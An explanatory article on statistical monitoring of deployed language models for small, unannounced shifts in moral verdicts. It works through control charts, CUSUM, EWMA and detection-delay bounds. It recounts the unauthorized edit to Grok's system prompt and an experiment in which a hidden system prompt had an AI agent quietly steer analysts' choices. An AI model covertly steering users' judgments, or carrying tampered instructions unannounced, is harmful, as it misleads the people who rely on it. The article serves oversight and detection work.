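# Statistical monitoring for small covert shifts in a deployed model's value judgments

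## What counts as a small covert shift, and does it happen?

Statistical monitoring of a language model's value judgments means repeatedly asking a deployed model the same moral questions and applying a fixed rule to decide when its answers have changed. Statisticians developed such rules for factories in the middle of the twentieth century, and hospitals and vaccine-safety programmes later adopted them. Applying them to language models is newer. People ask chatbots whether they should report a colleague, and companies use models to screen content or advise customers, but the software behind the answers can change at any time while its name stays the same. Researchers have tested most parts of a monitoring system separately, often on data other than moral answers, so there is less evidence that a complete system works than that its parts do.

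### The terms

A *verdict* is a model's answer to a question about what is right or acceptable, or what should be done, scored as a number. For instance, the score might be 1 if the model approves of a course of action and 0 if it does not. The *reference set* is the collection of questions the model answers in every round of monitoring. The questions are fixed because a change in the answers might otherwise only reflect a change in what people asked.

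The *baseline* is the distribution of verdicts on the reference set at the time the operator accepted the model as sound. It has to be a distribution because a language model's output is partly random, so an unchanged model will sometimes contradict itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites self-contradiction rates of 2.8% and 7.0% from an earlier study that tested the same model version twice on the same questions.

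A *shift* is any lasting change in the distribution of verdicts away from the baseline, whatever its cause. *Tampering* is a shift that someone causes deliberately and without authority. The *change point* is the unknown moment when the distribution changes. Xie (2026) describes the simplest case in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, where each scored answer Z_t follows the baseline distribution F₀ before the change point κ and a different distribution F₁ after it.

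Suppose a reference set has 200 questions, and at baseline the model approves in 62% of its answers. A fall to 59% is a small shift, whereas users would probably notice a gross shift, such as a fall to 20%, within days and without any statistics. A three-point fall in the average could mean that the model has become slightly less approving on every question, or that six questions have gone from certain approval to certain disapproval while the other 194 have not changed.

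A shift is *covert* when nobody tells the people who rely on the model about it, whatever the motive. An unannounced routine update causes a covert shift if it changes the model's verdicts.

### How verdicts change while the name stays the same

Most businesses and researchers use a commercial model through an API (application programming interface). Their software sends text and the name of a model to the provider over the internet, and the provider's computers send back a reply. Customers never have a copy of the model, and the provider decides which model each name refers to. Some names refer to a dated version that the provider commits to keeping unchanged, while others are aliases that the provider can switch to a newer version at any time.

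A model's verdicts can change while its name stays the same. The provider can replace its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller body of text, also alters the weights, and experimenters have deliberately used it to change a model's answers on subjects far from that text. Editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every user's message, takes minutes, requires no training, and affects every conversation from then on. Verdicts can also change when an operator tries to save money by running the model at lower numerical precision or cutting short the reasoning it writes before answering.

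Providers can also use routing, where software decides which of several models will handle a request. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, describe an OpenAI router that moves particularly sensitive conversations to models that reason at length, and note that outsiders cannot test it at scale. A new routing rule could therefore change the answer to a moral question even if none of the models changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) adds a cause from outside the provider, the day's news, which chatbots can reach through web search.

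Results can also depend on whether a model is tested through the API or the consumer app. Kirgis and colleagues compared ChatGPT in the app with the API models that OpenAI offers in its documentation for studying the app's behaviour. For ChatGPT-4o, the API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, as the app version. Someone who monitors only the API can therefore draw only weak conclusions about what users of the app receive.

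These causes explain why a single test before release cannot rule out later shifts. As Kaplan puts it, a model that passes on the day it comes out "is not necessarily the same model a month later". Xie notes that even when the weights stay fixed, the users, the documents the system retrieves and the policies that govern its refusals all change. Repeating the release test every week could still miss a shift, because release tests usually check whether behaviour is good enough, not whether it has changed. If the pass mark is 90% and the model scored 97% at release, it can lose five points and pass again. Detecting a shift requires comparing the model with a dated record of its past behaviour, and such records are often missing. According to *The Moving Target*, an audit of four families of open-source chat models, developers and reviewers often report scores on trust benchmarks without saying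 when they were measured.

### The documented cases

The clearest case of tampering involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" was made to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", and Grok began to post about "white genocide" in South Africa. Newsday (2025) reported that an xAI employee had made the change. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI conceded that the edit had bypassed its review process for prompt changes and promised to add checks and publish its system prompts.

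The effect was large. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that users noticed at once and the posts stopped within a few hours. The case is relevant because it took only one edit to a text file, made past the control that should have prevented it. An instruction to be slightly more sympathetic to one side would have taken no more effort, and nobody would have had a reason to look for it.

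Two months later users complained that Grok's answers had moved to the right. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift to a change xAI itself had made to the system prompt (Fortune, 2025). By his account, the shift involved no tampering. An observer who saw only the verdicts could not have told the two Grok cases apart, because the answers don't show whether a change was authorized.

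The US government's chatbot on America.gov changed even faster. When it went live on 29 September 2026, it answered a question about voter fraud in the 2020 election by citing federal assessments that had found no fraud large enough to alter the outcome. The next day it answered the same question by declining to comment on past elections, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still contradicted President Trump's claim about record inflation under his predecessor. The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated", and AFP could not establish whether anyone had changed the settings. The unexplained change was total on at least one question and absent on another, and an average over many questions tends to make such a change look small. The evidence is slight, though, because AFP quotes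 only one answer per day to the fraud question, and a model that answers partly at random can give different answers on the two days without having been changed.

In early October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues tested the model that OpenAI offered under the API name gpt-5-chat-latest, using fourteen opening prompts about conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience. Another language model played the user for twenty turns. A judge model, which is a language model that scores or categorises answers, graded each reply for four helpful behaviours, such as pushing back, and four harmful ones, such as treating a delusion as true. They compared the grades with mid-August results for the same prompts from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark. In August the model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October it showed on the order of ten times as much helpful behaviour as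 harmful behaviour. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, so a difference between the two test procedures is unlikely to explain the change.

The model's name had not changed in those two months. It ends in "latest", so customers could expect updates, but they could not tell from the name when one had happened. The change was therefore covert, but like the others so far, it was large. Most people would welcome its direction, and it affected how the model handled troubled users, which is related to moral judgment but is not a measure of it. Such changes are not new. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task, and they called for continuous monitoring.

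Evidence about moral values comes mostly from comparisons between released editions of models. Kaplan cites Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (2026), which traced changes in moral values across the released editions of 14 models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also reports that measured values move, and become more tightly clustered, over successive generations of GPT, Qwen and Llama. The movement has no reliable direction. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and measured how far each model's choices were from human ones. The distance grew from 1.1 to 1.2 and then 2.0 over three editions of the smallest Gemma model, but shrank from 1.1 to 0.8 between the second and third editions of the small Llama models.

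None of this is covert, because each edition has its own name and anyone can compare the two. But when a provider points an alias at a new edition, every product that uses the alias gets the differences without notice. By contrast, *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) gave moral vignettes to models on six platforms and found mostly stable profiles, with a few exceptions.

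The best evidence of small, unannounced shifts comes from the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* compares chatbots' ratings of the same presidential actions over 25 days. Ratings from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than ratings from two runs on the same day. For the Gemini and Claude models, ratings 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points. For comparison, those models differed from other models by 0.67 to 0.88 points on the same day. Part of the 25-day difference is the ordinary randomness also seen between same-day runs. The rest could come from updates, routing or the election news, and the study's design cannot separate these causes. Whatever the cause, test results should be reported with their dates. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang,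 2026), which tested ten models on twenty moral dilemmas, treats both the serving date and the model version as part of the system being measured.

So covert shifts happen, and small ones very probably do, although none of the cases above is at once deliberate, small and about moral verdicts. That is not very reassuring, given how these cases were found. The Grok and America.gov changes were noticed because they were glaring, and the others because researchers happened to have measurements from two dates. A small, deliberate change would not be glaring, and few people yet have the measurements needed to detect one.

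### Why a small shift can matter

If a model gives ten million verdicts and its approval rate moves by one percentage point, the net change is 100,000 verdicts. The number of individual verdicts that changed can be larger. If 5% of all verdicts switch from disapproval to approval and 4% switch the other way, the rate rises by one point, but 900,000 verdicts have changed.

Individual users are poorly placed to notice such a shift. Someone who asks twenty moral questions will encounter an average of 0.2 changed verdicts. Even if a customer asks a hundred questions of a model that approves about half the time, the approval rate they observe will typically differ from the true rate by about five percentage points through chance alone.

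How much those verdicts matter depends on whether people act on them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, for a realistic task on data about a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate what an advisory programme had achieved and recommend extending or ending it. The task included four choices of method, each with two defensible options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent received this instruction in a hidden system prompt, which also told it to stay honest and to give way if the data clearly supported the other option, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu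 merken* (2026).

The analysts followed the agent's lean 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, also reports that 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, and that only 15% mentioned the agent. The evidence is weaker for the final recommendation, where a lean moved the analysts' choice by 17 percentage points. With 50 participants, an effect of that size could be chance (p = 0.069).

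For monitoring, the finding means that human review is a poor substitute for measurement. The analysts were specialists with both options open to them, yet their work mostly followed the agent's lean. Reversing that lean changed their choice of method in about 72 cases out of 100, so if people took moral advice as readily, 100,000 changed verdicts would lead to roughly 72,000 changed decisions. That estimate is probably too high. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, notes that the task was relatively low-stakes and fairly value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to influence when a matter is important to them or the lean runs against their own. Many people have the kind of strong prior conviction about assisted dying that nobody in the trial had about yield per hectare.

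## How does a sequential detector decide that something has changed?

A sequential detector updates a statistic after every verdict, or every batch of verdicts, and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a control limit. In Xie's general form, the alarm sounds at the first moment t when the statistic W_t, computed from all the scores so far, exceeds a limit b. The detectors below differ in how they compute W_t, especially in how they treat older verdicts.

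This section uses one example for every detector. An operator repeatedly draws a question at random from the reference set, asks the model in a fresh conversation, and records whether the verdict is "permissible". At baseline, 10% of verdicts are "permissible". At some unknown moment, the model becomes slightly more lenient and the share rises to 13%. Because the questions are drawn at random, every verdict has the same chance of being "permissible", which keeps the arithmetic simple. If the operator asked the questions in a fixed order, each would need its own baseline rate, much as hospital monitoring charts adjust for patients with different risks.

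### Judging each batch alone: the Shewhart chart

Walter Shewhart devised the control chart in 1924 for Western Electric, which made telephone equipment. According to *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography (2008), the company had learned that adjusting a process after every departure from its average could make the product more variable. It needed a way to tell which departures called for action. Shewhart's chart plots a summary of each batch in time order, with limits three standard deviations above and below the expected value.

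Shewhart (1931) set the limits at three standard deviations because experience suggested that this struck an acceptable balance between the cost of searching for nonexistent trouble and the cost of overlooking real trouble. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, he notes that engineers seldom know the distribution of their measurements well enough to calculate exact limits. Chebyshev's inequality applies whatever the distribution, but it guarantees only that at least eight-ninths of the values lie within three standard deviations.

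Suppose the operator groups the verdicts into batches of 100. At baseline the share of "permissible" verdicts in a batch has a standard deviation of √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.03, or three percentage points. The limits are three standard deviations on either side of the 10% baseline, at 1% and 19%. An unchanged model crosses them in about one batch in 500. After the rise to 13%, a batch crosses the upper limit 3.2% of the time, so the operator waits 31 batches on average, or about 3,100 verdicts.

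The wait is long because the chart ignores earlier batches. Ten successive batches at 13% have a 72% chance of all passing. They contain an average of 130 "permissible" verdicts, compared with 100 at the baseline rate, an excess of 3.2 standard deviations. That total would usually be enough for an alarm, but the chart never computes it. This weakness was known from the start. A footnote in Shewhart reports a calculation by F. W. Winters for two groups of measurements whose averages differed by one standard deviation. With samples of four, the three-sigma rule detected the difference 4% of the time.

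Larger batches help, and a batch of 1,000 would reveal the rise to 13% slightly more than half the time. But the operator would have to wait for the end of a batch to detect even a large shift, and if the shift began mid-batch, the earlier verdicts would dilute it. The best batch size also depends on the size of the shift, which nobody knows in advance.

As a partial remedy, Shewhart later proposed treating seven or more successive points on one side of the centre line as a warning. In the example, the probability that seven given batches all exceed 10% is about 0.2% at baseline and about 15% after the change. This rule uses the order of the batches, but it gives a batch at 11% the same weight as one at 18%.

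### Scoring the evidence in one verdict

A better method scores each verdict by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the verdict's probability if the share of "permissible" verdicts is now 13%, divided by its probability if the share is still 10%. A "permissible" verdict has a ratio of 0.13/0.10 = 1.3, which favours a change. Any other verdict has a ratio of 0.87/0.90 = 0.967, which slightly favours no change.

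For independent verdicts the ratios multiply. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives each verdict a log-likelihood ratio score:

- "permissible": ln(0.13/0.10) = ln(1.3) ≈ +0.262
- any other verdict: ln(0.87/0.90) ≈ −0.034

The scores are unequal because "permissible" is the rarer verdict. A shift toward "permissible" raises its frequency by a larger proportion than it lowers the frequency of other verdicts, so each "permissible" is stronger evidence for a shift than each other verdict is against one. About eight other verdicts cancel one "permissible".

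While the model is unchanged, the average score is 0.10 × 0.262 − 0.90 × 0.034, or about −0.0043 per verdict. After the change it is about +0.0046. This second figure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures the average evidence that one verdict gives for the change. The change in sign makes detection possible. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) note in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that the expected score is negative before the change and positive after it whenever the two distributions differ.

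### Page's CUSUM

If the operator knew that any change came at verdict k, the sum of the scores from k onwards would measure the evidence for it. Since k is unknown, the CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, uses the largest such sum over all possible values of k.

Recomputing every sum after each verdict would be laborious, and Page's method avoids it. After a new verdict, the best starting point is either the one that was best before, in which case the new score is added to the old sum, or it lies in the future, in which case there is no evidence yet and the sum is zero. So one number is enough:

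S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + s_t), with S_0 = 0

Here s_t is the score of verdict t. The alarm comes when S_t reaches the control limit h.

The table follows eighteen verdicts, four of them "permissible". It also shows the plain running sum, which never resets.

| Verdict number | Answer | Score per verdict | Plain sum afterwards | CUSUM afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | other | −0.034 | −0.068 | 0 |
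| 3 | permissible | +0.262 | 0.194 | 0.262 |
| 4–10 | other | −0.034 | −0.044 | 0.024 |
| 11 | other | −0.034 | −0.078 | 0 |
| 12 | permissible | +0.262 | 0.184 | 0.262 |
| 13–14 | other | −0.034 | 0.116 | 0.194 |
| 15 | permissible | +0.262 | 0.378 | 0.456 |
| 16–17 | other | −0.034 | 0.310 | 0.388 |
| 18 | permissible | +0.262 | 0.572 | 0.650 |

The first two verdicts would take the sum below zero, so the CUSUM stays at zero. Verdict 3 raises it to 0.262, and the next eight lower it. At verdict 11 the sum would be −0.010, so the CUSUM resets to zero. Three of the next seven verdicts are "permissible", too close together for the others to cancel them, and the CUSUM rises to 0.650. If it then crossed the limit without another reset, verdict 12 would be the best estimate of the change point, because it was the first verdict after the CUSUM was last at zero.

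There is no cause for alarm yet, because an unchanged model gives four or more "permissible" verdicts in eighteen about one time in ten. The control limit, h, is usually several times higher than the current score. Operators set it by simulating an unchanged process and adjusting h until false alarms are as rare as they want. *Debate* (Steiner and Woodall, 2016) describes a surgical chart for a baseline death rate of 10%, designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death. Its limit of 3.4 gave about one false alarm per 1,300 patients.

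The reset makes little difference over eighteen verdicts, but a large one over a long quiet period. After 1,000 verdicts at baseline, the plain sum is about −4.3 on average. If the model then changed, the sum would need more than 900 further verdicts to climb back to zero. Steiner and Woodall call this the building up of credit. They simulated a surgeon whose patients died at the expected 10% rate except for six deaths in a row, at patients 94 to 99, and compared the CUSUM with a popular hospital chart that plots a sum that is never reset. At patient 100, every CUSUM was over its limit, compared with 32% of the unreset charts. Six deaths in a row is a large shift, and the same credit would hide a small one for longer.

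Many papers write the CUSUM in different units. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) uses C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + x_t − k), where x_t is 1 for the event of interest and 0 otherwise. Dividing both scores in the example by 0.296 gives this form, with k = 0.114. The divisor is the logarithm of the odds ratio, which *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) uses to define the size of a shift. The constant k is the break-even rate. The CUSUM tends to rise if the true share of "permissible" verdicts is above 11.4%, and otherwise it keeps falling back to zero. Choosing 13% as the rate to detect therefore means treating a rise to 11% as mostly noise.

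Moustakides proved in 1986 that the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average detection delay of any detector with the same false-alarm constraint, provided the assumed rates are right.

### The exponentially weighted moving average

S. W. Roberts introduced a different detector in 1959, the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA. It estimates the current share of "permissible" verdicts, giving recent batches more weight:

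E_t = λ x_t + (1 − λ) E_(t−1)

Here x_t is the share in the latest batch and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The average starts at the baseline share, as *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction* (2022) specifies for yes/no data. With λ = 0.1, the latest batch makes up 10% of the average, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%. With λ = 1, older batches have no weight and the EWMA becomes a Shewhart chart.

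Averaging reduces the noise, so the limits can be much closer to the baseline. If one batch has standard deviation σ, the EWMA's standard deviation settles at σ√(λ/(2 − λ)). For batches of 100 verdicts and λ = 0.1, that is 0.69 percentage points instead of three. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) places the limits 2.814 of these standard deviations from the baseline to get one false alarm per 500 batches. In the example, the limits are 8.1% and 11.9%. The Shewhart chart's upper limit is 19%, so a model that settles at 13% can stay below it for a long time. The EWMA moves towards 13% and must pass its 11.9% limit on the way.

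A rise from 10% to 13% equals one standard deviation of a 100-verdict batch. For a shift of that size, Lucas and Saccucci calculate an average wait of 10.3 batches with this EWMA and 54.6 with a Shewhart chart with the same false-alarm rate. Their Shewhart figure is longer than the 31 batches above partly because they assume that the spread of the measurements stays the same, whereas yes/no counts become more variable when the rate rises from 10% to 13%.

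The EWMA and the CUSUM perform almost equally well. Lucas and Saccucci tuned both to detect a shift of one standard deviation and matched their false alarm rates. The EWMA took 33 observations to detect a shift of half a standard deviation and the CUSUM took 38, while both took about four to detect a shift of two standard deviations. They concluded that the choice between them could be based on convenience. The EWMA's one weakness is that it doesn't reset. If chance has brought the average close to its lower limit when the model becomes more lenient, the average must rise back from there before it can signal the change. In their example, this increased the time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 9.8 observations to 13.3.

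Both detectors can also be slow when the shift is already present as monitoring begins, for instance after a repair that did not work. The operator can shorten the delay with a head start, by running two EWMAs, one starting halfway to the upper limit and the other halfway to the lower. In Lucas and Saccucci's calculations with λ = 0.1, this cut the wait for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.3 observations to 6.9, while the average run length without a shift fell only from 500 to 468.

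### The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, named after Albert Shiryaev and the same S. W. Roberts, uses the likelihood ratios themselves, without logarithms:

R_t = (1 + R_(t−1)) × Λ_t, with R_0 = 0

In the example, Λ_t is 1.3 for a "permissible" verdict and 0.967 for any other. Multiplying out the formula turns R_t into a sum with one term for each possible change point, where each term is the product of all the ratios since that point. The CUSUM keeps only the logarithm of the largest term. The difference matters most when many possible change points have moderate support and none stands out, which is typical of a small shift.

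After the eighteen verdicts in the table, R is 29.0. If the model has not changed, the average ratio is 0.10 × 1.3 + 0.90 × 0.967 = 1, so each verdict raises the expected value of R by exactly one, to 18 after eighteen verdicts. The observed 29 is a little high, in line with the modest CUSUM.

The same property makes the control limit easy to choose without simulation. R has reached the limit when a false alarm occurs, and its average value at that moment equals the average number of verdicts so far. A limit of 50,000 therefore guarantees an average run length of at least 50,000 verdicts if the baseline rate is correct and the verdicts are independent.

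### Watching for harsher and more lenient verdicts

The CUSUM in the example can detect only a rise in leniency. If the share of "permissible" verdicts fell from 10% to 7%, the CUSUM would keep returning to zero, and alarms would be even rarer than with an unchanged model. To detect that fall, the operator runs a second CUSUM alongside the first, in which a "permissible" verdict adds ln(0.07/0.10) ≈ −0.357 and any other verdict adds ln(0.93/0.90) ≈ +0.033. The operator responds to whichever CUSUM crosses its limit first. Shiryaev–Roberts detectors also need a second statistic to cover both directions, while an EWMA needs only limits on both sides.

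Adding a second chart increases the rate of false alarms. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, ran paired charts on the rate of newborns in poor condition at a Bristol hospital. In simulations for first-time mothers, the upward chart alone gave one false alarm per 1,730 births, the downward chart alone gave one per 1,030, and the two together gave one per 650. The false-alarm rates add up (1/1,730 + 1/1,030 ≈ 1/650), so an operator who wants to keep the original average run length has to raise both limits and accept a longer delay in detecting real changes.

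Monitoring only one direction to avoid that delay would be risky for moral verdicts. A hospital mostly needs to detect deterioration, but a model can go wrong by condemning too much or permitting too much.

### When the size of the shift is unknown

The scores of +0.262 and −0.034 depend on the guess that the new rate is 13%. The *generalised likelihood ratio* replaces the guess with an estimate. For each possible change point, the operator takes the share p̂ of "permissible" verdicts since that point and uses it as the new rate. If x of the n verdicts since then were "permissible", the evidence is

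x ln(p̂/0.10) + (n − x) ln((1 − p̂)/0.90), where p̂ = x/n

and the detector's statistic is the largest such value over all possible change points. Suppose that 16 of the last 100 verdicts were "permissible". With p̂ = 0.16 the evidence is 1.72. Scores tuned to 13% would give 1.35 for the same verdicts, and scores tuned to 20% would give 1.20.

An estimate fitted to the observed data always scores at least as well as a fixed guess, even when the pattern it fits arose by chance. A single "permissible" verdict, treated as a stretch of length one, has p̂ = 1 and scores ln(10) = 2.30, which is higher than the score for the 16 in 100 above. The operator must therefore raise the limit or ignore very short stretches. The computation also grows with every verdict, because each one adds a possible change point.

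Ross and colleagues built a related detector that needs neither the old rate nor the new one. It splits the record at every possible change point and applies Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both parts had the same rate. It then compares the most extreme result with a limit found by simulation. To save computation, it considers only recent change points and keeps older data as a single count. In simulations of a rise from 10% to 20%, with a false alarm about every 500 observations, the detector took 56 observations to detect a change that came after observation 300. A CUSUM given the exact old and new rates took 44. When the change came after only 50 observations, the CUSUM still took 44, but the detector took 163 because 50 observations are too few to establish the old rate. A model with a long baseline record should be closer to the 300-observation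 case.

A simpler approach is to run several CUSUMs in parallel, tuned for example to 11.5%, 13% and 20%, and raise the alarm when any of them crosses its limit. Each CUSUM stores only one number, although the limits must again be higher to offset the extra false alarms. Lucas and Saccucci recommend a simple version of the same idea for their moving average, which is to add very wide Shewhart limits, at 4 to 4.5 standard deviations, so that a large shift triggers an alarm at once.

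Another option is an adaptive chart, which revises its estimate of the shift as data arrive. An adaptive chart does not always detect a shift much faster than a Shewhart chart. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports simulations in which the charts tracked two quantities at once. The adaptive chart took about a third as long as the Shewhart chart to detect a halving of one quantity's average, but about three-quarters as long to detect a 50% increase.

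### What bad tuning costs

Lucas and Saccucci's tables show how long charts take to detect a shift that differs from the one the operator had in mind. The three charts below each give one false alarm per 500 observations. The entries are average waits, and the percentage points give the size of each shift in the running example, with batches of 100 verdicts.

| True shift, in standard deviations | In the example | EWMA, λ = 0.05 | EWMA, λ = 0.40 | Shewhart chart |
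|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 points | 84 | 224 | 374 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 points | 29 | 71 | 201 |
| 1 | 3 points | 11 | 14 | 55 |
| 2 | 6 points | 5.2 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 9 points | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

A weight of 0.05 is about the best choice for detecting a shift of half a standard deviation, and 0.40 is close to the best for a shift of two. Tuning for a small shift delays detection of a large one by only a batch or two, while tuning for a large shift delays detection of a small one by dozens of batches. These calculations assume independent, normally distributed measurements rather than moral verdicts, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact delays. The pattern is a reason to tune a detector for covert shifts to the smallest shift that would matter.

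The CUSUM behaves the same way because of its break-even rate. A chart tuned to a rise from 10% to 20% breaks even at 14.5%. If the true share rises only to 13%, the average score is still negative, and an alarm depends on chance. Over a short period, the lost sensitivity can look minor. Steiner and Woodall simulated a death rate that rose from 10% to 12.5% at patient 100. At patient 200, charts tuned to doubled odds stood above their limit in 12% of runs, and they report that a chart tuned to the true rise would have signalled in 15% of cases by then. But 100 patients are too few for either chart to detect so small a rise reliably, and the gap between the charts widens as data accumulate.

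A wrong baseline can do more damage than a wrong guess about the shift. Ross and colleagues simulated a rise from 10% to 20% with a CUSUM designed for a rise from 20% to 30%. The average delay was 497 observations, compared with 44 for a correctly designed chart. The new rate of 20% matched the chart's baseline, so the chart raised alarms only at its false alarm rate, about once every 500 observations.

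Underestimating the baseline causes false alarms. In the running example, the chart starts to climb once the true share passes 11.4%. If the operator estimates the baseline from 1,000 verdicts, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a model whose true share has always been 11.5% could easily show 10% in that sample. The CUSUM would then drift up to its limit although nothing had changed. With 10,000 baseline verdicts, the standard error falls to 0.3 points and an error this large is very unlikely.

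## How long does it take to catch a small shift?

Raising a detector's control limit makes false alarms rarer but also means real shifts are detected later. Statisticians have worked out how much delay each reduction in false alarms adds. For small shifts, the delay depends far more on the size of the shift than on the number of false alarms the operator will accept.

### Average run length and worst-case delay

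The *average run length*, written γ, is the expected number of verdicts before an alarm when the model has not changed. If the operator collects 1,000 verdicts a day, a γ of 100,000 means one false alarm every 100 days on average, and a γ of one million means one every 2.7 years.

*Detection delay* is the number of verdicts between the change point and the alarm. It depends partly on chance and partly on the detector's state at the change point. A CUSUM that is already halfway to its limit by chance will, on average, signal sooner than one at zero. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, Lorden (1971) removed this ambiguity by using the worst case, which is the largest average delay over every possible change point and every possible record of verdicts before it. For the CUSUM, the worst case is a sum of zero at the change point. The sum also starts at zero, so the worst-case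 delay equals the average delay when the model has changed before the first verdict.

Worst-case delay is a cautious criterion, and using it affects which detector looks best. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) simulated a shift of half a standard deviation with four detectors, all set to an average run length of 1,000. The CUSUM had the smallest worst-case delay. When the change came later in the record, the Shiryaev–Roberts detector and two detectors that assume a probability for each change point were faster on average. An operator who doesn't know when a change will come has good reason to prefer the worst-case criterion.

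### The best possible delay

Lorden's problem is to find the detector with the smallest worst-case delay among all those with an average run length of at least γ. He showed that as γ grows, the smallest achievable delay approaches

ln γ / I

where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per verdict after the change. The formula has a simple rationale. After the change, the evidence rises by I per verdict on average. While the model is unchanged, the evidence counted from any given verdict has a probability of at most e^(−h) of ever reaching h. A limit of about ln γ therefore keeps false alarms down to roughly one in γ verdicts, and the evidence needs about ln γ / I verdicts to climb that far.

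Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that the CUSUM solves Lorden's problem exactly for every γ, not only for large γ, when its limit is set so that its average run length equals γ. The proof assumes that the verdicts are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known.

The CUSUM's delays are therefore the shortest possible with the same data, so an operator who needs a faster alarm has to collect more verdicts per day or ask questions whose answers provide more evidence.

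### The delay in verdicts and days

As Ramtin and colleagues note, the best achievable delay generally has no closed formula when observations arrive one at a time. There is an exact formula for an idealised case in which they arrive continuously, as a Brownian motion (a continuous random walk) that acquires a steady drift μ at the change point. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, use these standard results for a CUSUM with limit h:

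average run length = (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1)

worst-case delay = (2/μ²)(e^(−h) + h − 1)

In this model, evidence accumulates after the change at an average rate of μ²/2, so I = μ²/2. The delay is then roughly (h − 1)/I. Climbing to the limit at the average rate would take h/I, and the resets shorten this by about 1/I because they cancel unfavourable evidence. The run length grows with e^h, so each unit added to the limit makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer.

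For the rise from 10% to 13% "permissible" verdicts, I is 0.0046. If γ = 100,000, h must satisfy e^h − h − 1 = 100,000 × 0.0046 ≈ 461, so h = 6.15. The delay is then 5.15/0.0046, or about 1,100 verdicts. The table gives results for smaller shifts and a longer run length, alongside those from Lorden's formula.

| Share of "permissible" rises from 10% to | γ, in verdicts | Delay, in verdicts | Delay at 1,000 verdicts a day | ln γ / I, in verdicts |
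|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 100,000 | 1,100 | 1.1 days | 2,500 |
| 13% | 1,000,000 | 1,600 | 1.6 days | 3,000 |
| 11% | 100,000 | 5,700 | 5.7 days | 21,300 |
| 11% | 1,000,000 | 9,800 | 9.8 days | 25,600 |
| 10.5% | 100,000 | 14,000 | 14 days | 84,000 |
| 10.5% | 1,000,000 | 29,000 | 29 days | 101,000 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 500 verdicts, or half a day, to the delay for the three-point shift. Reducing the shift from three points to one multiplies the delay by five or six. The delay depends on the logarithm of γ, while the evidence from each verdict is roughly proportional to the square of the shift. An operator who accepts frequent false alarms to catch a shift sooner therefore gains little time, at least for shifts of a point or more. For the half-point shift, however, making false alarms ten times rarer doubles the delay.

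Every figure in days depends on the query rate. At 200 verdicts a day, detecting the one-point shift with γ = 100,000 takes 29 days instead of 5.7, and false alarms come every 500 days instead of every 100.

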